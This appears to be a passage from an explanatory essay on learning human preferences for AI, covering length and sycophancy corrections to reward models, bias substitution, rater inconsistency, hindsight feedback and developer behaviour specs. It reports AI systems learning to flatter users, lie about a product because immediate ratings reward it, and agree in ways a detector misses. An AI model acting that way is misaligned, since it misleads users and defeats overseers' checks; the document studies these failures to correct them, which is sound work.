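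The case for the earlier standpoint is strongest when the system caused the change and scored higher because of it. The system then helped produce the later approval, and counting that approval as success rewards the system for producing more. Using the earlier standpoint doesn't require holding people to everything they used to want, because people also have preferences about how they change. Charlie could reasonably say at the outset that he wants a therapist who will challenge him, even though he can't say what he will think afterwards. Someone who asks for help learning to enjoy jazz has agreed in advance to a change of taste, but Bob agreed to no such change. An earlier preference can therefore allow a change without determining its outcome, and a system could respect that by influencing people only in ways they had accepted beforehand.

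Alice is still a hard case under this rule, because she accepted one kind of influence in advance and later withdrew her consent. The assistant would have good reason to defer to her if she had changed her mind by herself, but much less if it had spent months soothing her worries. Nobody could tell which had happened by looking at her order for fast food, so a developer would need a record of what the assistant had said to her.

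The rule also needs an earlier self whose preferences the system did not shape, and that self gets harder to find the longer people use these systems. When Bob signs up for a new assistant, he may have already spent ten years reading feeds that ranked posts by engagement, or writing posts for likes.

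## Whether the distortion can be corrected from choice data

A developer can't go back and ask Bob what he wanted before his ten years of ranked feeds, and has only the choices that Bob and people like him make now. But if cues distort those choices in a regular way, the developer might be able to estimate the distortion from the choices alone and subtract it.

### Treating cues as a measurement error

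A consistent error can be corrected once its size is known, and raters' preference for longer answers may be an error of this kind. The rater who picked the longer answer about fractions also judges pairs of roughly equal length, and a statistician can learn from those choices what else she cares about. Combining both kinds of pair makes it possible to estimate how much length raises an answer's chance of winning. If being longer adds 0.405 points to an answer's score, as in the earlier example, subtracting 0.405 from every longer answer gives the two fraction answers equal scores and keeps the information from the votes about accuracy and tone. Chatbot Arena uses the same idea to adjust its ranking for style.

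This is cheap and works on data that developers already have. The case for it is strongest where people reject the cue. The workers who judged isolated pairs mostly rejected jargon that the reward models favoured, so removing the models' bias toward jargon brings their scores closer to people's judgments.

### Four corrections

The simplest correction charges for length. If $n$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, the developer trains on

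$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

With $\lambda = 4$, fifty extra tokens lower the score by two points. The developer can choose $\lambda$ by hand, or fit the reward model's scores as a weighted sum of several cues and subtract the part due to length.

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer showed a given cue, such as jargon. They had a language model rewrite the losing answer to include jargon, then added the new pair to the training data with the original winner still marked as better. Jargon appears only in the losing answers of these added pairs, so a reward model can't predict the winners by rewarding jargon.

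After this training, the reward models disagreed with the majority of workers on 32.5% of isolated pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and the workers favoured a cue fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But the results varied widely between cues. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured these two cues more than people did, so training them to always prefer the response without the cue overcorrected them.

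The result for structure depends on what counts as an error. The workers liked lists, so a reward model that learns to penalize lists scores worse on this measure. But if the workers would reject lists on reflection, the same change could be an improvement, even though a measure based on their quick picks would count it as a failure.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi correct for each rater separately. Their paper *BA-DPO* (2026) extends direct preference optimization. Let $u$ be the system's current lead for the winning answer over the losing one. Ordinary training minimizes the average of $-\ln\sigma(u)$. The corrected version minimizes

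$$-\ln \sigma\left(u + \theta_k d\right)$$

where $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s lean toward the cue. The number $d$ is 1 if only the winner has the cue, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 if they are alike. Each comparison then pushes the system toward the winner with a strength proportional to $1 - \sigma(u + \theta_k d)$.

Suppose the system starts with no lead for either answer, so $u = 0$, and every rater leans toward the long answer by $\theta = 0.405$. A win for the long answer pushes with strength 0.4, because the lean already explains part of it. A win for the short answer pushes with strength 0.6, because it happened despite the lean. In a hundred comparisons the long answer wins sixty times and the short one forty, so the total push is 24 in each direction and the system learns nothing about length. Without the correction, every win pushes with strength 0.5, so the total push is 30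 toward the long answer and 20 toward the short one.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the correction in a case where the right answer was known. They ended each response with a signature and had sixty simulated raters lean toward certain names, coded by gender and race. The system initially used the groups of names about equally. Ordinary training raised the probability of a favoured group to between 0.96 and 0.99, and the correction removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With 227 real raters, ordinary training made answers 68 to 96 tokens longer, depending on the model, and the correction removed about half of the increase. A method designed specifically for length removed 77% to 89%, but the resulting systems favoured short answers. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the researchers don't claim to know how much of the increase should have been removed.

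The last correction targets sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues look for a system that agrees with users' false claims no more often than the starting model did, but is otherwise as close as possible to the system that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that exactly one system fits this description, and that a developer gets it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every agreeing answer to a given prompt:

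$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

$\beta$ is the optimization pressure, $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of its correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, and $\lambda^*$ is just large enough to bring $m_1$ down to $m_0$. Because this factor is the same for all agreeing answers, the better ones keep their advantage over the rest.

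In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 1, nine in ten corrections scored 0 and the tenth scored 5. At $\beta = 0.2$ the averages are 1.221 for agreement and 1.172 for corrections, so the penalty is about 0.21. At $\beta = 1$ the rare excellent corrections already make agreement less common, so the penalty is zero.

To use the formula, the developer must know that the user's claim is false and have a detector that recognizes even implied agreement, and votes supply neither. A system trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The penalty also holds agreement at the starting model's level, which may already be too high. Shapira and colleagues did not train a system with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

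### When the pressure moves to another cue

Removing one cue from the score leaves the system under the same pressure to raise the score by other means. Lamparth and colleagues call the resulting failure reward bias substitution, and they produced it with an ordinary length penalty. They trained a small language model against a public reward model, using three strengths of penalty ($\lambda$ = 0, 4 and 8) and four training runs at each. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest one:

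| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer got higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and more often wrong. Training without the penalty had not affected confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Scores on a multiple-choice exam stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that exam would have concluded that the training had worked.

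One plausible explanation is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" and makes answers sound more confident. Agreeing may also take fewer words than disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. However, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the training runs.

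The loss of accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, so that rise may not fully explain it. A model that writes less also has less room to work out an answer. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, but Ferrara and colleagues saw something similar in a different setting. When they applied a published length correction at its recommended strength, answers collapsed to 138 tokens, and more of them used headings, lists and other formatting than after ordinary training.

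Developers usually check a correction by having the reward model score a fixed audit set of prompts and answers before and after it. But the optimized system writes new answers, and their features depend on the model that the developer started from. Suppose two starting models each write equal numbers of short and long answers, and 30% of each model's answers sound confident. A penalty then triples the ratio of short answers to long ones, so three quarters of each model's answers are short. In the first model, short and long answers are equally likely to sound confident, so the confident share stays at 30%. In the second, half of the short answers and a tenth of the long ones sound confident, so the confident share rises to $0.75 \times 50\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 40\%$.

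Both systems have the same audit set and reward model, so every audit score is the same, even though the penalty had a side effect in only one of them. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which the same correction gives identical audit results but different outcomes: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the audit set would not help tell them apart, because they differ in answers outside the set.

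They also re-tested a published method that adjusts scores for length. It cut the average correlation between length and score across a whole set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, all four of the strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured longer ones.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on such corrections. Many of the methods may work well, but none of the papers reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to other cues. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two cases found only in the re-tests. Another twelve measured an improvement in the optimized system but did not fully track what happened to other cues. The remaining thirteen did not measure the optimized system's true quality.

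Better testing would address much of this. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model from at least two different starting models, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. Even if these tests found no distortion, they would cover only the cues that somebody thought to measure.

### One set of choices, several sets of values

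Even a perfect test of substitution requires deciding which cues are errors. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this can't be decided from votes when raters share a lean. If one rater leans toward length by 0.2 points and another by 0.6, we can infer the difference of 0.4 from their votes. But lowering both leans by 0.2 and adding 0.2 points to the real quality of long answers would leave the model's prediction for every vote unchanged, so the average lean could be all bias, all value or any mixture.

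The choice greatly affects the trained system. In the earlier example, 30% of the starting model's answers were long. Optimization at $\beta = 5$ should raise that share to 76% if the raters' 0.405 points for length reflect value, and leave it at 30% if they reflect bias. By default, the correction keeps the cue about as common as it was in the starting model, but a developer can set another target. Ferrara and colleagues describe this as a normative decision that the labels do not determine. The decision is easy for the signatures, because a person's name should not affect how good an answer is, but much harder for length.

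The problem goes deeper than one method. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things that nobody can observe, a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$, where

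$$p(R) = \pi$$

and has to work backward to both. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. Here are four accounts of the rater who picks the longer of two equally accurate answers:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Length | She picks what she likes best | The longer answer |
| Accuracy | She mistakes length for accuracy | The longer answer |
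| Brevity | She always picks what she likes least | The longer answer |
| Nothing in particular | She picks length regardless of what she wants | The longer answer |

More observations don't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what the person will do in every situation, and all four accounts can still fit her behavior.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of both planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no account can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. An absurd account can come very close to that minimum, such as one in which she gets one point for doing whatever she does and always takes the point. A realistic account has to separate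 her values from her haste, her false beliefs and her habits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd account. Reversing both parts of the realistic account, so that she wants the opposite and always acts against her wishes, adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity barely separates the realistic account from its opposite.

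This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, but that term has no agreed definition.

Two explanations of the rater's choices can make identical predictions and still require different behavior from an AI assistant. If she loves length, the assistant should give her long answers, but if she loves accuracy and misjudges it, long answers exploit her mistake. In physics, by contrast, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that discusses the paper, points out that the choice between two theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference.

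People work out each other's values every day and seldom consider that a friend might be trying to get the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions that no amount of observation could have given them. Their result means that a system needs such assumptions too, and someone has to supply them. The absurd accounts are then easy to exclude. But a general assumption that people are fairly sensible can't distinguish someone who values length and chooses rationally from someone who values accuracy but is biased toward length, because both are ordinary people.

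More specific assumptions can correct the distortion, given the right data. A developer might assume that a person's pick reflects her values better once she knows the relevant facts. The colleague's remark that both answers have the same content would then separate a rater who values length from one who was misled by it, since only the first would keep her pick. Or the developer might believe raters who say they want correct answers. On questions with a known answer, each wrong answer that wins because of its length would then count as a mistake. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a third source of information, a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased, which would determine the average bias toward length that the votes alone can't. But somebody must decide how much length should count before calling those raters unbiased.

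### Checking whether a choice reflects any preference

Every method discussed so far assumes that some preference lies behind each pick, distorted or not. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption too. They sort ratings into four types and suggest a different treatment for each. They also classified 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which a rater gave an identical prompt and answer scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

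| Type | What lies behind the rating | Suggested treatment | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight | 57% |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way; interpret with caution | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the process, such as careless reading | Fix the task or screen raters | 9% |
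| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Train on it | 2% |

One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. The shares in the table describe only ratings that contradicted each other. Most of the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues compared did not, so the table doesn't imply that only 2% of preferences are genuine.

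The tests measure consistency by checking whether a rater gives similar scores when she sees the same item later, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, when the answers appear in another order, and when different items raise the same issue. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among ratings of requests with equivalent meaning, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

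Filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the harm verdicts because the more consistent raters tended to see more harm. Filtering therefore affects what the system learns. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, because someone who rates almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

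Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that a rater can consistently apply a different criterion from the one the developer intended. If she reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", she may still pass every consistency test. They suggest interviews and comparisons between groups of raters to find such differences.

Value capture is harder to detect because the tests check for consistent ratings, and the clarity that draws people to metrics also makes their ratings consistent. For example, the rater who has adopted her scoring sheet as her idea of a good answer counts the same three points when she sees the same pair a month later, when the question is reworded, and when the answers are swapped. She also applies the same sheet to fractions, history and cooking.

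A rater with richer values may be less consistent without making more mistakes. She might care about brevity in one answer and reassurance in the next without being able to state a rule. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters are captured by the sheet they follow, and the other 70 judge more freely. If a developer removes the 50 least consistent raters and all of them come from the 70, the captured share rises from 30% to 60%. The remaining data would look cleaner but depend more on the sheet.

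This argument rests on what capture is, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test for capture. They do list one sign of a genuine preference, that it predicts what people do outside the survey, and checking for it could expose some captured raters. The check would identify raters who choose by the sheet only at work, but miss those who also do so at home.

### Training raters to fit the model

Developers can also reduce the mismatch by changing how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained fifty for reaching the goal.

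People can compare such clips by adding up the points earned in each, or by judging how close the driver's decisions came to the best ones available. These two standards can rank the clips differently, because a driver may earn more points while making worse decisions. If raters judge decisions but the learning method assumes they are adding up points, the method will infer their values incorrectly, even if the raters make no mistakes.

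The researchers tried three ways to get people to choose as the method assumes: showing them the relevant totals, training them to apply one of the standards, and changing only the question. The first two made people's choices match the intended standard closely, and the new question helped in some settings. Showing the totals isn't possible in practice, because a developer who knew them wouldn't need to ask. When people were trained in one game and tested in another, they no longer followed either standard, possibly because the procedure had tired them.

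Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their approach tries to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. This claim is believable in the game, because the rules fix what everything is worth. It is much harder to establish for chatbot answers, because nobody has a list of the rater's values to compare before and after.

Training raters improves the data when it clarifies which question they are answering. An income survey gets better answers if it specifies whether to include tax, and specifying this doesn't change anyone's income. Likewise, a developer might tell raters to judge an answer by how well it would serve the person who asked. A rater who likes detail and one who likes brevity could both follow that instruction and still disagree about the fractions.

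An instruction to give one point for restating the question is different because it imposes a standard, which the two raters can follow only by giving up their disagreement. Either instruction could make raters agree more and make the reward model predict them better, so neither improvement shows which kind of training took place. Checking which disagreements disappeared would be more informative. Raters who had been using "helpful" in two senses should agree more once they know which is meant. If those who disagree about detail for its own sake also start to agree, the training has probably replaced their judgement.

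A developer can legitimately impose a standard on raters. If the developer wants medical answers to follow the evidence, there is good reason to train raters to check that they do, regardless of which answers the raters like. But the resulting votes measure how well answers meet the developer's standard, so the developer should not present them as the raters' own values.

A rater who has used a standard every day for a year may no longer have a view separate from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study training that long. Their training did not carry over to another game, which is discouraging for the method but also suggests that a short course does not easily change how people judge in general.

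## Training on what people endorse on reflection

A rater who has used a scoring sheet for a year may have no view of her own left to recover, but most people who rate answers or use chatbots haven't worked that way. If a developer can't separate value from bias in their votes, it can instead ask for judgements they make after thinking or after learning how things turned out. This assumes that a judgement deserves more weight if the person stands by it on reflection. But "on reflection" can mean several things, and different meanings can lead to different systems.

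### Three kinds of endorsement

A person can endorse a conclusion after deliberation, when she has had time, the relevant facts and a reason to weigh them, or endorse a choice in hindsight, when she has lived with the result and is glad of it. Harry Frankfurt described another kind of endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), where he argued that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him to act. If he takes the drug because of the craving, he acts against the desire he identifies with.

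One person's three kinds of endorsement can disagree. Suppose the rater has a mathematics exam in a month and studies with a chatbot that can give her full solutions, hints or puzzles. She thinks it over and chooses hints, because she expects to learn more by working out the answers herself. Then her child falls ill, she loses two weeks, and the exam turns out to repeat standard questions. Looking back, she wishes she had asked for full solutions. Throughout, she has also wished that she studied out of curiosity instead of fear of failing, and only the puzzles made her curious. A developer would build her a different tutor depending on which kind of endorsement it collected.

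Each kind of reflection has a weakness. Deliberation relies on predictions, which may be wrong. Hindsight has more information, but luck can distort it, since hints may have been a sensible choice that illness happened to spoil. Frankfurt's kind, forming desires about one's desires, requires neither information nor care, and he accepted that people can do it capriciously. They can even want a metric to determine what they do, like Nguyen's Fitbit buyer, who hopes that the step count will come to drive their behavior.

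### What reflection can correct

Reflection most easily corrects the choices of raters who rushed or mistook a long response for a careful one. These raters change their choices once they have more time or the facts, so nobody has to estimate their bias.

Reflection can also expose application capture, because a rater captured in this way still describes her values richly. A developer could ask her before a shift what makes a good answer, then afterwards show her the pairs where her picks depart from what she said. If she said "correct and easy to use" but keeps choosing answers that restate the question, she has to explain the difference. She may realize that she was following the sheet, or decide that her description was incomplete and that she does care about detail. The developer could not tell which from her choices alone. The exercise would not expose wholesale capture, and reflection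 can itself favour whatever is easy to measure.

Collecting better judgements does not reduce the optimization pressure, however. Of a hundred raters, sixty picked the longer answer. Suppose that, on reflection, thirty of those sixty switch to the shorter answer and the other thirty still prefer the longer one because they like detail. Raters now prefer the longer answer 30% of the time, so its score advantage falls from $\ln(60/40) = 0.405$ to $\ln(30/70) = -0.847$. In the system where 30% of answers started out long and the pressure was $\beta = 5$, training on the raters' first picks made 76% of answers long. Training on their considered picks would make fewer than 1% long, so the thirty people who want detail on reflection would almost never get it. A developer who collects reflective preferences therefore still has to reduce the pressure or learn which users want which kind of answer.

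### Feedback after the outcome

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that such a rating depends on a prediction of how things will go, and that the advice itself shapes the prediction. They compare two ways of valuing a conversation. In simplified notation, let $z$ be the user's state of mind afterwards, $s$ the state of the world and $U$ how well things turn out for her:

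$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes about the world, and $P_W$ is the forecast of a separate world model that doesn't take the chatbot's reply as input. Her state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what she does next, but it affects the forecast of what her actions will bring only in the first formula.

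Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set at the best price is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the shop's chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K and she is 90% sure it is right, her expected value from buying it is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If the chatbot tells her that no set has 8K, she buys nothing and expects 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the lie. Once she has bought the set and found that it lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1 to her, while the truth would have been worth 0, so ratings given in hindsight favour the truth.

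Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because it shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. A large language model simulated the user, the world and the evaluator. Smaller models learned from its comparisons, 10,000 for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing restaurants and advising students on courses. With immediate feedback, users' satisfaction rose during training while their real benefit fell. In the shopping task, the benefit ended below zero with immediate feedback and above zero with simulated hindsight.

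Two hundred people then tried the trained shopping assistants. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked an assistant about products whose features were hidden. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on simulated hindsight |
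|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two models received almost the same first ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either. For the model trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with what people actually got, but for the other model they did.

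This is good evidence that hindsight corrects false beliefs about a product, but it doesn't tell us about capture, because the researchers told participants what to want and the outcome showed only whether they got it. A shopper who has come to care about resolution because shops print it on the box would still be happy with an 8K set in hindsight.

The method also depends on the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors are not especially harmful, because they don't depend on the chatbot's words and the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them. That removes the incentive to deceive, but training can still teach the chatbot to act on an error. If the world model wrongly predicts that expensive televisions make people happy, training will reward the chatbot for selling them. Real hindsight also helps only if the outcome occurs and the person recognizes it.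 In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users who had adopted false beliefs kept approving of Claude's responses.

### Whether people come back

Recommender systems can look at behaviour for signs of what users value in hindsight. In the Kleinberg model, impulse prolongs a session, but users decide deliberately whether to open the app. Shirali makes a similar distinction. If this is right, users' decisions to return provide information about what they value that can't be learned from session length.

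Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. They model the times at which a user returns, on the assumption that temptation brings people back soon or not at all, while real value has a lasting effect. A simple model of this kind is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{i} \left( a_i\, e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_1} + b_i\, e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_2} \right)$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the user's rate of opening the app at time $t$, $\mu$ is her usual rate, and the sum runs over the items she has already seen, each at its own time $t_i$. The effect of temptation, $a_i$, fades quickly because $\tau_1$ is short. The effect of value, $b_i$, fades slowly because $\tau_2$ is long.

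For example, let $\tau_1$ be one day and $\tau_2$ fourteen days. A moreish clip has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and a useful lesson has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$. Right after viewing, the clip adds 0.5 to the rate of return and the lesson adds 0.3. A week later, the lesson still adds about 0.12 and the clip adds almost nothing. A platform that measured only returns on the same evening would promote the clip.

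Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, so they showed that it can separate value from temptation if users behave as the model assumes, but real users may not. People return for years out of habit, or because their friends are there. They also leave for good reasons, as the rater might after a chatbot has taught her fractions. The value of an item also changes with the occasion. Shirali mentions that the listener whose favourite singer distracts her at work may want to hear that singer in the evening, so a system that classed those songs as temptation would serve her badly then.

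### Asking people, and asking them why

A platform can also survey a small share of users about whether an item was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and rank items by those predictions. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, described such a system in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and predicts ratings for viewers who didn't answer. His post does not show how much the surveys changed what people watched.

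Surveys have their own distortions. Suppose 80% of viewers were glad they watched a video, but those who weren't are twice as likely to answer. The satisfied share in the survey would then be $80/(80+40)$, or about 67%. The timing of the question also matters. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study judged each tweet right after reading it. An answer given the next morning might be closer to a reflective preference, but fewer people would remember the tweet.

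A survey question also limits people to the choices its designer thought of. The method in *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets users control a recommender in ordinary language instead. Someone could ask for calm music until five o'clock, which is hard to express through clicks.

Other researchers use conversation to help people work out what they want before a system learns from them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Blair, Larson and Law had a language model lead each participant through a dialogue in which they criticized examples of an AI agent's behaviour and developed their own standards. A second model then used the dialogue to score new behaviour for that person. In studies with 30 participants, these scores predicted people's judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than a similar method without the reflective dialogue.

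Because the scores are individual, this approach could serve the thirty raters who like detail without imposing their taste on everyone else. But accuracy may have risen because the dialogue gave people standards that they then applied more consistently, not because it uncovered views they already had. For example, participants may start to care about completeness if the model asks about it in every conversation.

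### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Some developers now refer to what people would endorse on reflection in their public descriptions of how a model should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* accepts the forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it, but this may change if she has said that she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return because it brings them real value and not out of compulsion. It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

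Usually nobody asks the user to reflect, so Claude has to predict what she would say if she did. The prediction may be reasonable, but it is Claude's judgement about her rather than one she has made.

OpenAI addresses this risk in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that rejects two extremes. A model that optimizes for immediate approval is of little use in cases that users did not foresee, while one that privately decides what they really want undermines their agency. The model may therefore point out that a user could regret an angry email and help her think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

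The update also affects cues such as length and format. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance on the grounds that answers should adapt to each user's preferences, as inferred from their feedback and context. This could give people who like detail more of it. But if those inferences rest mainly on quick reactions, the model would again be relying on revealed preferences. OpenAI does limit slant, though. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what she seems to want to hear.

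These are statements of intent, and both companies admit that their models fall short of them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles. Anthropic describes its constitution as crucial to training, and The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that the company uses it to create synthetic training data. Outsiders therefore know something about the method, but not whether people who rely on Claude are later glad they did. Anthropic could find out by asking them a month later.

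For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behavior. The company changed the text in response to some disagreements, though changing the Spec does not by itself change a model. OpenAI has also added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, which give users a moment to reflect regardless of how the company trained the model.

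### Whether there is a considered preference to find

Behavioural economists often attempt something similar. They try to work out what a person would have chosen without mistakes, and treat that as what she really prefers. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. In their view, psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

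They discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever dessert they come to first. Even with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, a customer may feel like cake when she sees the cake first and like fruit when she sees the fruit first. She has made no error of reasoning, so correcting her errors does not produce a single preference. If an economist says she really prefers one of them, that judgment comes from the economist's idea of how she ought to choose.

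Several methods for learning from reflection are open to this criticism. Shirali assumes a fully rational system 2. Liang and colleagues score every outcome by a fixed set of preferences that the user has from the start. This did no harm in their experiment, because they had assigned the preferences themselves, but for chatbot answers it would assume the point in dispute, that users already have such preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed about a third of the contradictory ratings they examined to opinions that people had formed on the spot, and in those cases there may be no settled view for reflection to recover.

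The best reply is that people can correct a particular mistake without having a complete set of consistent preferences. The shopper who bought a television because of a false claim, and now wants to return it, was misled even if neither she nor an inner agent has a true ranking of all televisions. Likewise, the rater who stops preferring the longer answer after learning that it adds nothing has corrected a belief about that answer.

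Unlike an economist who calculates what people would choose, a developer who asks them can use a view that a rater forms while thinking, without claiming that she held it all along. But someone then has to defend the conditions in which she formed it. That is easy if she had ten minutes with both answers and the relevant facts, but not if she was asked a leading question.

The developer could also check whether raters have a settled view by asking for their considered judgements with the answers presented in more than one way. If raters who have time and full information still favour whichever answer comes first, reflection has not given them a settled view. The system shouldn't learn a strong preference from these judgements, and could offer both versions or ask the user.

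### Who gets to overrule a choice

Even when a user has a considered preference, acting on it can be paternalistic. Suppose she asks a tutor for a quick answer, and it gives her hints instead because most people, on reflection, are glad to have learned something. She may resent this. In his later work, Sugden argues that people have reason to want the opportunity to get whatever they want at the time, whether or not their choices are consistent. On this view, the developer should not decide which of her choices are mistakes.

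That objection is much weaker against giving her information than against overriding her. If a system points out that two answers have the same content, she is still free to pick the longer one. A system that follows her clicks faces the same problem, because its developer has decided to count her impulses but not her regrets. Cases where she has asked for help against her own later wishes are harder.

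The Model Spec covers a case in which a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. As thezvi explains, if she later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with her first. If she says she wants it despite her earlier instruction, the model should order it. In Frankfurt's terms, her instruction expresses a desire about which of her desires she should act on. OpenAI's rule keeps her from overriding that instruction absent-mindedly, but she can still do so if she is determined. thezvi would like people to be able to set restrictions that take at least considerable effort to undo.

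A firmer lock would help a user whose craving passes, but it would also frustrate one who has changed her mind for a good reason. She could avoid some of that frustration by asking in advance for an hour's delay instead, after which she could have the cake if she still wanted it.

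## Whether people's reflective values are already shaped by metrics

An hour's delay helps someone who wants a cake now and will later change their mind, but not someone who will still judge by the same standard. For example, a woman who cancelled dinner with friends to reach her step target may think it over calmly the next day and conclude that she was right to cancel because she reached the target.

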